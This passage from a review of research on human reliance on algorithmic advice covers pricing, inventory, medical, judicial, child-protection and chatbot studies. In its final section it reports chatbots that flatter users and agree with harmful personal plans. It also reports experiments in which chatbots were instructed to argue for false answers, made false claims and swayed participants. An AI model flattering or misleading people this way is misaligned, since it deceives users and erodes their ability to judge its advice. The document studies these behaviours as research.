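Human judgement may have helped here and hurt in the earlier trial because people intervened at different points. Merchants in the later trial changed a forecast that the algorithm then turned into a stocking decision, whereas buyers in the earlier one replaced the decision itself. Someone who hears from a supplier that a part is selling well has learned something about demand, and correcting the forecast uses that knowledge directly, much as in the remedy for naïve advice weighting. But the trials also differed in other ways, and neither compared changing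 forecasts with replacing decisions.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion shop, that tested what happens when a company blocks overrides. Zalando's algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country every week. Its price applies unless a manager intervenes, and interventions accounted for about 7% of daily prices. Managers can only lower prices, and they have to give a product the same discount in every country. They know about fashion trends that the data don't yet show, but some also told the researchers that they distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked.

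The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the risk, Zalando included only the half of overrides it expected to do worst, based on the difference in predicted profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. It blocked these for a random group of products without telling the managers. The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group. The table shows the effects on products whose overrides were blocked.

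| Overrides blocked | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 countries: half with the worst predictions | +30% | −65% | +237% |
| Eight countries: all | +14% | −39% | −13% (not significant) |
| Eight countries: half with the worst predictions | +14% | −27% | +11% (not significant) |
| Eight countries: half with the best predictions | +14% | −50% | −32% |

The 12-country result doesn't show that managers' overrides are harmful in general, because it left out the overrides most likely to work. The 237% increase in profit is also less impressive than it looks, because some of these products would have lost money with the managers' discounts. Total profit with those discounts was therefore small, and even a modest gain is a large percentage of it. In the eight-country experiment, blocking similar overrides had no effect on profit distinguishable from zero.

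Blocking the better half of overrides clearly reduced profit. Huelden and colleagues think these overrides worked partly because Zalando limits how far the algorithm can change a price in one week. A manager who is confident that a style has gone out of fashion can change it by more. The prediction identified both good and bad overrides, so the company could block only those that look unprofitable. Both experiments lasted about two weeks, though, which may be too short to show what happened to clothes that remained unsold at the higher prices.

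Human adjustments to companies' demand forecasts also have mixed results. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments usually helped, especially when they were large.

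Loan officers seem to do better when they can see a specific reason to doubt a recommendation. In a field experiment by Wang and colleagues, also summarised in the *Management Science* introduction, people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications better together than either did alone. The benefit was greater when people overrode recommendations because they had noticed inconsistencies in them.

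### Incentives without distrust

Someone can believe a forecast and still have good reason to override the recommendation based on it. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* reports on a May 2026 assessment by ReFED, a food-waste nonprofit. ReFED found that managers of American grocery shops often override AI ordering recommendations and buy too much fresh food. Their employers usually penalise them much more for empty shelves than for spoiled food.

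A standard inventory formula shows what such penalties do. A manager who wants to minimise the expected penalty should order enough that

chance of not running out = penalty for a missing item / (penalty for a missing item + penalty for a wasted item)

Suppose a shop sells an average of 100 boxes of strawberries a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and demand follows a bell curve. If a missed sale and a wasted box cost the company the same, the order should have a one-half chance of covering the day's demand, so the algorithm recommends 100 boxes. If the manager's performance review counts a missed sale as four times as bad as a wasted box, the best order for the manager is 117 boxes, which has a 4/5 chance of covering demand.

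The manager accepts the forecast but overrides the recommendation every day. Evidence that the algorithm is accurate wouldn't change this, and the manager would still order 108 even if a better model halved the uncertainty in the forecast. The company could stop the overrides by changing the performance review or, if it does care that much about empty shelves, by building the review's penalties into the algorithm.

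ReFED's assessment doesn't show how many overrides the penalties cause. The car parts research that FM magazine describes is more informative because managers used the same model for two kinds of shop. They overrode it about equally often for company-owned and independent shops. But downward overrides, where managers left out a part the model recommended stocking, made up only 7% of overrides for company-owned shops, compared with 37% for independent shops.

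Distrust of the model would presumably affect both kinds of shop in the same way. The difference seems to come from the owners of the independent shops, who worried more about cash and saw the model as a way to sell them more stock. The distrust was theirs rather than the managers', but the managers gave in and overrode the model. These decisions were worse, because the rejected parts would often have sold. Choi and colleagues suggest supplying parts on consignment, so that an owner pays for a part only once it sells.

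Rewarding good results can make people rely more on an algorithm. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, described in the *Management Science* introduction, participants who estimated Airbnb prices used algorithmic advice more when their pay depended on performance. But Zara's managers and the vending machine workers also had reasons to increase sales, and they still resisted the recommendations. A bonus for revenue won't have much effect if managers think they can earn it by clearing stock, or if it doesn't compensate workers for the extra work.

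### Having to justify the decision

Managers also have to explain their decisions to people such as auditors and lenders. Accountants distinguish operating decisions, such as whether to sell an asset, from reporting decisions, such as what value to declare for it. Others are more likely to scrutinise a reported figure, so *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) tested whether people use algorithms differently for the two kinds of decision.

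The 410 participants were American online workers rather than managers. They imagined owning a house and estimated its value, either to decide whether to sell it or to report the value on a business loan application. They then saw an estimate from an estate agent or an online valuation algorithm and gave a final answer. The advice was always 6% below their first estimate. Some participants also learned that 90% of the advisor's valuations came within $5,000 of the sale price. The table gives the average weight of advice for three of the four combinations.

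| Purpose | Advisor | Weight with no accuracy rate | Weight with the 90% accuracy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell | Algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Loan application | Algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Loan application | Estate agent | 0.58 | 0.79 |

When people had no accuracy rate to go on, they gave the algorithm more weight if they had to report the value to a lender. Aghazadeh and colleagues think this is because an algorithm looks objective, which makes its figure easier to defend. In a follow-up experiment, people whose goal was to be objective favoured the algorithm over the agent more than people whose goal was to be accurate.

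For the loan application, the accuracy rate made people rely more on the agent but not on the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10% of valuations that miss, and forgive a person more readily than an algorithm for those misses. However, people already gave the algorithm's valuation a lot of weight, which left less room for an increase. The key statistical test was also only just significant.

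People filling in the loan application were not much more concerned about justifying their use of the advice than people deciding whether to sell, averaging 3.82 and 3.44 respectively on a seven-point scale. The two situations also differ in other ways. The advice was always lower than the first estimate, so people may have moved toward it on the loan form because a cautious figure seemed safer to declare.

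Scrutiny had the opposite effect on the freelancers hired by Almog, perhaps because the evaluator saw how much they relied on the AI. A loan officer, by contrast, checks only whether a valuation is reasonable, and an algorithm's estimate can help to defend that valuation. A company that reviews managers' override rates could therefore change those rates just by letting managers know about the review.

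## How do doctors, judges and caseworkers weigh algorithmic advice?

Doctors, judges and caseworkers differ in how they weigh algorithmic advice. General practitioners moved their estimates slightly more than halfway toward a cancer calculator's, while radiologists gave an AI's probabilities much less weight than their own readings. Child-protection workers made better decisions with a risk score, although they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. These differences partly reflect how much information each professional had that the algorithm lacked. They may also reflect which mistakes professionals have to defend and which ones nobody discovers.

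### A cancer calculator for general practitioners

British general practitioners (GPs) can use QCancer, a calculator that estimates a patient's chance of having cancer from symptoms, risk factors and details such as age. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, tested how 157 GPs responded to it. Each GP read 20 descriptions of invented patients with possible signs of bowel cancer and estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have the disease. They then saw the calculator's figure and answered again. GPs who wanted to keep their first answer had to retype it, so they could not keep it just to save effort.

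The GPs' first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and their final ones by 6.4. The average weight of advice was 0.54, compared with 0.39 in the meta-analysis of advice experiments. But the GPs gave the calculator a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 12% of cases. They ignored it in 29% and adopted its figure in 27%. They changed their first estimate less when they were more certain of it.

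Even a weight of 0.54 was probably too low. The descriptions contained little except the factors that the calculator uses, so the GPs had almost no information of their own to add. Pálfi and colleagues therefore put the ideal weight close to 1. A GP in a real surgery can see how ill a patient looks and may have known them for years, which could justify a lower weight.

Half of the GPs first read that the calculator came from the records of 2.5 million patients, and that it gave patients with cancer a higher score than patients without it about 90% of the time. These GPs revised their estimates by 0.4 percentage points more than the others, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The information may have made little difference because most of the GPs already thought well of cancer calculators. They had also volunteered for a study that they knew was about algorithms, so other GPs might be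 harder to persuade.

Large revisions to their risk estimates seldom changed what the GPs said they would do. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (2022), Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi report that the same GPs changed how inclined they were to refer a patient in 26% of cases, but switched their decision in only 3%. A GP who lowers an estimate from 40% to 20%, for example, would presumably still refer the patient urgently. The weight of advice on an estimate can therefore greatly overstate the advice's effect on a patient's care.

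### Radiologists and a second reading of the same X-ray

Radiologists examine the image themselves, so they have more to contribute than the GPs did. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) describes the experiment with the radiologists whose weights served as a comparison for the fact-checkers. In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, sometimes with an AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average judgement of five experienced specialists.

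The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their assessments 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. This assistance improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The first is the underweighting already described. In the 2026 version of the study, the log-odds formula has a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own reading. The AI's evidence here is the log-odds of its probability minus the log-odds of the condition's overall frequency. Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse, because someone who underweights good evidence still moves in the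 right direction, but not far enough.

The second mistake, correlation neglect, explains the harm. The radiologists treated the AI's probability as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist puts the probability at 40% after reading the X-ray, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above the overall frequency, the radiologist counts it as further evidence of disease, and the formula gives about 50%. But whatever raised the AI's figure above 10% probably also contributed to the radiologist's 40%. If the AI detected the same shadow and still arrived at a lower figure, the radiologist should probably lower the estimate.

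Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference. 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI too little weight, in an experiment where the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability. People appeared to give the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate.

AI advice may also lead radiologists to use their private information badly. In an experiment in *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, clinical history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most informative. When they also saw the AI's predictions, those were the cases where their assessments moved further from the benchmark. It can be rational to rely less on a patient's history when better evidence is available, but that explains only part of the change.

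### Changing the radiologist's job

Radiologists can avoid these mistakes if they don't have to combine the two sources. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Agarwal's co-author Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol called for a clear separation of roles in an editorial summarised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

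A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women compared traditional breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram in the AI-supported group, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image.

Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that this arrangement caught more cancers with less reading. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group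 had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was no worse on this measure. An earlier analysis, cited in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), found that AI support reduced radiologists' screen reading by 44%.

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had to combine two probabilities into one. The Swedish score mainly determined how much human attention each mammogram would get, which didn't require anyone to weigh it against their own opinion. The marks on the image did require judgement, but a radiologist can look at a marked spot and see whether it is suspicious, whereas a probability of 30% gives them nothing to inspect.

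This may be why the Swedish arrangement worked better, but the two studies also differ in the disease, the AI and the comparison group. The Swedish trial tested the score and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Radiologists who keep the final say

Many hospitals let radiologists decide how to use an AI's prediction. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American health system after it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the AI predicts a clot, it moves the scan to the front of the queue and shows an alert with the suspicious area highlighted. Radiologists agreed with 84% of its predictions of a clot and 97% of its predictions of no clot.

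Radiologists could show this gap even if they never made a mistake, so it doesn't show that they resist bad news from an AI. Suppose 10% of patients have a clot, and the AI detects 90% of clots but wrongly flags 2% of the other patients. Out of 1,000 scans, it flags 90 correctly and 18 wrongly. A radiologist who was always right would agree with 83% of the flags and 99% of the all-clears, which is close to the pattern in the data.

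Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun to defer to the AI without checking as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't yet distinguish these explanations. The hospital system also improved the AI's interface during the study, which could have contributed to the drop.

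Radiologists still differed greatly after five years. Some rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all. Those who hovered the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the flags. Agreement was 81% among those who rarely hovered, and also among those who hovered over nearly half of the alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely hovered bypassed the AI, while those who hovered over nearly half examined its findings closely and found more to dispute.

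### When advice is costly to defy

Professionals have "recommendation-dependent preferences" when they follow advice partly because an error made against it would be harder to defend, like the judge in the earlier example who fears repercussions. In the model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a decision maker chooses between a safe option, such as detaining a defendant or ordering a test, and a risky one, such as releasing the defendant or skipping the test. Let n be the cost of choosing the safe option needlessly, and h the cost of a bad outcome after the risky one. The decision maker should take the risk if the chance of a bad outcome is at most

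n / (n + h)

If a crime by a released defendant is four times as costly as a needless detention, a judge should release anyone whose risk is 20% or lower. Now suppose the judge bears an extra personal cost, e, when a bad outcome follows a release that the algorithm advised against. For these defendants, the limit falls to

n / (n + h + e)

If e is as large as h, the new limit is 1/9, or 11%. Suppose a judge considers everything, including the algorithm's assessment, and puts the risk at 15%. The judge would release the defendant if there were no extra cost, but follows the recommendation to detain because of it.

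A recommendation can also make a judge more likely to release a defendant. If a needless detention is twice as bad for the judge when it goes against a recommendation to release, the risk above which the judge detains rises to 2/6, or 33%. The judge would then release a defendant with a 25% risk, whom they would have detained without the recommendation.

The extra penalty for defying a recommendation could come from an audit or public anger. It could also be psychological, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and they may measure losses from what the algorithm recommended. The model implies that designers should issue recommendations less often when people are penalized for defying them, and that giving none can help when the algorithm is unsure.

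People can have recommendation-dependent preferences and still underweight algorithmic advice. A doctor might barely change their estimate of a patient's risk after seeing an algorithm's figure but still order the test it recommends. Whether the doctor counts as discounting the advice therefore depends on whether a study measures the estimate or the decision.

The paper that presents the model contains no original data, but it cites Albright (2023) on bail. Albright compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with similar cases in which they did not, and found that lenient recommendations made judges more lenient. One explanation is that a judge who follows a lenient recommendation expects less blame if the defendant later commits a crime.

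### Judges' departures from risk scores

Judges respond to risk scores but also depart from them for their own reasons. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the sentencing of people convicted of serious crimes in Virginia. After the state introduced a risk score, defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones. But judges seemed to use the score less over time, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

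When judges departed from the score, they were systematically lenient toward young defendants, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. So although this leniency looks like a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, the judges were pursuing another aim that the score did not account for. Zara's managers did this too, but the judges' other aim has a legal and moral basis.

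Other departures are harder to justify. Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white defendant.

Most judges' overrides also seem to make bail decisions less accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and seemed to use relevant private information more and react less to conspicuous events.

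A randomised trial in Wisconsin was more favourable to human judgement. Imai and colleagues (2023) compared a judge's decisions with and without a risk assessment, and found that the assessment had little overall effect. In a later analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions, and that the assessment alone would have done worse than the judge. The trial had only one judge, who may have been as good as the best 10% in the other study, so both sets of results can be right.

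### Outcomes observed only for some decisions

Judging whether an override was right requires knowing what would have happened without it, and for many decisions nobody finds out. A court learns whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not what a detained defendant would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it limits what both they and professionals can learn about an algorithm.

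Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants, of whom 30 would commit a crime if released. A judge releases 20 of them against the recommendation and picks fairly well.

| | Released against the advice | Detained as advised |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 20 | 80 |
| Would commit a crime if released | 4 | 26 |
| Would not commit a crime if released | 16 | 54 |
| What the judge finds out | Who committed a crime | Nothing about what they would have done |

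The judge sees four crimes after overriding the algorithm and none after following it, but does not see that 54 detentions were needless. Someone who learns from visible failures would conclude that overriding is dangerous, although only 20% of the released defendants committed a crime and 32.5% of the detained defendants would have. Recommendation-dependent preferences would make this worse, because the judge would have to defend the four decisions that visibly failed.

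Medicine has a milder form of the same problem. Pálfi and colleagues note that a GP sees few patients with possible cancer and gets too little feedback to judge a calculator's accuracy. They therefore expect GPs not to lose confidence in the calculator the way people do after seeing an algorithm make mistakes. For the same reason, a GP who wrongly distrusts a good calculator is unlikely to find out.

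In the study of blood clots, only 3.8% of patients returned for another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had first diagnosed a clot and the AI had predicted none, both found no clot in 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved a real clot. The patients who returned are also unlikely to be typical.

Researchers have found partial solutions. Angelova and colleagues used the fact that cases are assigned to judges almost at random, and that some judges release defendants others would detain. Agarwal and colleagues had a panel of specialists assess every X-ray, so every case had a benchmark, although the panel could be wrong. A third solution is to use records of what happened to everyone, whatever the professional decided.

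### A risk score that caseworkers used without following

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used Colorado's hospital data to measure harm even among children whom nobody had investigated. Their trial covered 4,681 children reported to a county's child-protection service between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years.

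The score summarised past records, most of which workers could look up themselves. It did not factor in the new allegation. Workers noted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, although they faced no penalty for ignoring it.

The score led to better results for children. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. The share of children with extremely high values on this index fell by 60%.

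When workers could see the algorithm's score, they chose different children to investigate among those with similar scores. They didn't investigate more families or shift their investigations toward children with high scores, so a measure of adherence would have shown almost no influence. With the score available, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children whom workers decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards.

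Workers had good reasons not to follow the score mechanically. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and forbids one if the allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect. Many high-scoring families had also been investigated recently, so another investigation might have achieved little. Workers have to decide how much an investigation would help, and the score measures only how much danger a child is in.

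Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising a family's history, which left workers more time to think about the new allegation. The teams' notes offer some support. When workers could see the score, they wrote more often about custody and siblings, and about whether a problem was new or old. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. But the trial can't rule out that seeing any number at all would have reminded workers to consider the family's past.

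A low score does seem to have directly changed decisions about one group, Black children. Among children with below-average risk, workers without the score were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the score, the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it would have prevented no more harm than workers who could see the score, and would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children. This comparison relies on assumptions about how much an investigation helps, because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided whom to investigate.

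### What college advisors add

College advisors also seem to act on information that their algorithm lacks, but the evidence is weaker. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a programme at Georgia State University in which software warned advisors about students at academic risk. Advisors then met the students and chose among 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling. In a randomised trial with 1,037 students, the programme raised graduation rates by 7% after six years.

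Schechtman and colleagues tested whether advisors' choices were related to students' later results after accounting for the information available to an algorithm. If students look identical in the data, but those who receive a certain kind of help tend to do better or worse, the advisors may have known something the data did not show. Five kinds of help, which made up about two thirds of all the help advisors gave, showed this pattern. The advisors' notes often mentioned money problems or personal circumstances.

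Passing the test doesn't prove expertise, because an advisor might suggest career counselling mostly to motivated students who would have done well without it. The two-thirds figure isn't an override rate, because the researchers had no record of the past risk scores and couldn't tell whether advisors were following the software. The trial compared the whole programme with ordinary advising, so it can't show how much the algorithm contributed.

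### Stakes and liability

Professionals don't seem to automatically discount algorithms when the stakes are high. The GPs gave a cancer calculator more weight than students usually give advice about dates or distances, and radiologists with real patients rejected fewer of the AI's flags over time. But the GPs' patients were fictional, and experiments with real patients rarely record an estimate made before the advice is seen, so nobody has measured how much more or less weight people give advice when a life is at risk.

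If a missed disease is harder to defend than an unnecessary test, liability should lead doctors to accept advice that raises their concern and resist advice that lowers it. Agarwal and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea, in which radiologists always report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. It fitted the data worse than their own explanation, and radiologists lowered their probabilities on average when the AI gave a condition a very low probability. This is only weak evidence about how doctors behave in hospitals, because nobody could sue these radiologists over their answers about past patients.

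Caseworkers also make decisions that can end in a child's death, but the way they worked in the trial may have made it easier to disagree with the score. The whole team had to agree on each decision, so no worker had to defend one alone. Managers had told them that the score was there to complement their judgement, and training examples showed them when to set it aside. Every team in the trial worked this way, so the results can't show whether a caseworker who decided alone and feared blame would have used the score equally well.

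## Do people resist or follow advice from chatbots?

People usually follow a chatbot's advice at least partly, and they often give up their own answer when a chatbot argues against it. They defer to a chatbot that has always been wrong about as readily as to one that has always been right, unless they learn the right answers. Most of the evidence comes from quiz questions, a pension exercise and conversations about personal problems. In the pension exercise and a small forecasting game, researchers also measured how much weight people gave AI advice.

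### What a conversation adds

A forecasting formula gives only a number, while a chatbot can also give reasons, answer objections, sound confident and flatter the person it is advising. Reasons could help people judge advice, because a weak argument may reveal a bad recommendation, but a fluent argument can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. People learn nothing from flattery about whether the advice is right, and they learn little from a confident tone if the chatbot always sounds confident.

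Style can affect how people judge advice even when the content stays the same. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, showed 285 American adults advice on invented money problems. The facts, figures and recommendation stayed the same, but the advice was written in the neutral, analytical style of an AI, the structured style of a financial planner or the informal style of an online forum. Readers who saw no label rated the planner's style above the AI's on eight of ten measures, including their intention to rely on the advice. Correct labels had little additional effect. The differences were modest, and participants made no real decisions.

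Flattery may also change the advice itself. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng, which found that chatbots tended to agree with people who asked for personal advice, even when those people described harmful or illegal behaviour. When a chatbot approves of what someone already plans to do, they have no conflicting advice to discount, so they may seem to follow its advice even though it didn't change their plans.

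### Five conversations with a chatbot

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on whether people learn how much to trust a chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered those five again.

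The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, so the share of participants who changed their answer is a switch fraction.

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question the participant was unsure about. Participants saw the correct answer after every conversation in the first experiment but never in the second. The third randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. It ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the chatbot was always wrong on it. The fourth recruited American adults online, showed them the correct answers, and ended with a question they felt confident about,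 whether or not they had answered it correctly.

The table shows how many people switched to the chatbot's answer on the last question after a conversation.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown | Chatbot had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
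| 3: confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be chance. With feedback, people followed a reliable chatbot far more than an unreliable one, but this did not always help them. The 67% abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of, because a chatbot that had been right four times now gave a wrong one.

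Feedback also gave limited protection to people who were unsure. In the first experiment, 61% of participants switched to the answer of a chatbot they had just seen fail four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Participants rated this chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so many followed advice from a source they considered unreliable. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

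Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and falls when people see errors. In their fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the chatbot in their first conversation switched to its answer. A good record may still add some trust, since people in the third experiment followed the reliable chatbot more often when feedback confirmed it had been right.

### Which parts of the conversation persuade people?

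Half of the students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only one line stating the chatbot's answer, without reasons. Only 17% of them switched on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. With feedback, a good record also made people more likely to follow the one-line answers (25% against 6%), and its effect was not clearly larger in conversation. People may treat a chatbot's record much as they treat a formula's, and conversation may make the advice more persuasive.

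Jones and colleagues looked for the source of that persuasion in 3,563 transcripts and found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. When the chatbot flattered the participant at any point, the odds of a switch were about 1.5 times as high, equivalent to a 79% chance instead of 71%. The link was stronger for flattery in the chatbot's first message, which is less likely to be a response to someone who has already been persuaded. But flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the switches. It also can't be essential, because GPT-5, used in the fourth experiment, flattered people much less than GPT-4.5, used in the first three, and was still very persuasive.

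Holding firm seems to matter more. Chatbots abandoned their assigned answer in 4% of conversations. Those that disagreed with the participant won 71% of the time when they held firm, but only 8% when they gave in. Nearly all of these concessions came when the chatbot was defending a false answer, so participants' objections sometimes exposed a mistake.

### Chatbots against human advisors

In the fourth experiment, 263 people received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant given the same instructions. Their final answer matched the advisor's in 83% of conversations with the chatbot and 65% of those with a person, including conversations in which the two already agreed. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the gap was wider, at 83% versus 50%.

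Participants weren't told whether their advisor was a human or a chatbot. Almost everyone who talked to the chatbot guessed correctly, but those who talked to a human did no better than chance. The chatbot's messages were about four times as long and used far more mathematics, so its advantage probably came largely from what it wrote. In the label experiments by Logg and colleagues, by contrast, the advice was identical. The human advisors were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that people would follow a chatbot over an expert.

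A good record made people more likely to follow the chatbot's advice, but had no significant effect for human advisors. On the last question, people followed a human advisor 51% of the time if that advisor had always been right, and 45% if the advisor had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisors often explained correct answers badly, so people may have given them less credit for being right. One advisor, for example, claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

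### Does the truth have an advantage?

Conversation should help people resist bad advice if false answers are harder to defend than true ones. Jones and colleagues found a limited effect of this kind. Across the first and last conversations in all four experiments, chatbots that disagreed with participants won 81% of the time when they argued for the truth and 71% when they argued for a falsehood.

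The difference was close to zero for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 percentage points for those who were 90% confident. People are more likely to ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when the truth has the least advantage. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

In the fourth experiment, human advisors won 65% of disagreements on the last question when they argued for the correct answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. The chatbot won 78% and 63%, a difference just short of statistical significance. A skilled arguer may be able to make either answer sound right.

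These experiments probably exaggerate how easily an ordinary chatbot changes people's minds. The researchers chose questions that people found hard, and in the first two experiments only 49% of participants' initial answers were right. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, and all those in the first three experiments were students at one American university. The chatbots were also instructed to win the argument, whereas an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake may correct itself when someone objects. On the other hand, five short conversations in one sitting can't show how much trust people develop over months of use.

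### A pension portfolio

People moved a moderate distance toward AI advice in a pension experiment. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees, all of whom choose the investments in their own workplace pensions, to divide an imaginary pension balance among 11 investment products. The employees then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI and could revise their own. They earned a bonus of up to 30,000 won based on the simulated performance of their final portfolio.

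The recommendations were fixed tables that two OpenAI models had produced in 2024 from the same product information. GPT-4 Turbo's table was aggressive, with 30% in one very risky product, while GPT-4o's was cautious and more spread out. Each participant saw one of the two at random and was not told which model had produced it. Half also saw a short explanation.

With 11 products there is no single distance to cover, so Choi and colleagues adapted the weight of advice. For each product, they multiplied the change the person made by the change the AI suggested. They then added up the results and divided by the sum of the squared suggested changes. Suppose someone has everything in fund A, the AI recommends 50% in A and 50% in B, and the person settles on 70% in A, 20% in B and 10% in C. The weight of advice is

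(30 × 50 + 20 × 50 + 10 × 0) / (50² + 50²) = 0.5

The person went half of the way toward the recommendation, and also made a change that the AI had not suggested.

In the experiment, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved toward the recommendation. Participants who revised gave the recommendation an average weight of 0.51. The average across all participants was 0.41, close to the 0.39 in the meta-analysis of advice experiments.

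Because some people might have moved toward a sensible portfolio just by thinking again, Choi and colleagues compared two groups randomly assigned different recommendations. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. Getting the aggressive recommendation raised the expected annual return by 1.2 percentage points and the standard deviation of returns by 2.1 points. It made no detectable difference to the return people could expect for the risk they took. The choice of chatbot can therefore affect how much risk someone takes in their retirement portfolio, even if they follow the advice only partly.

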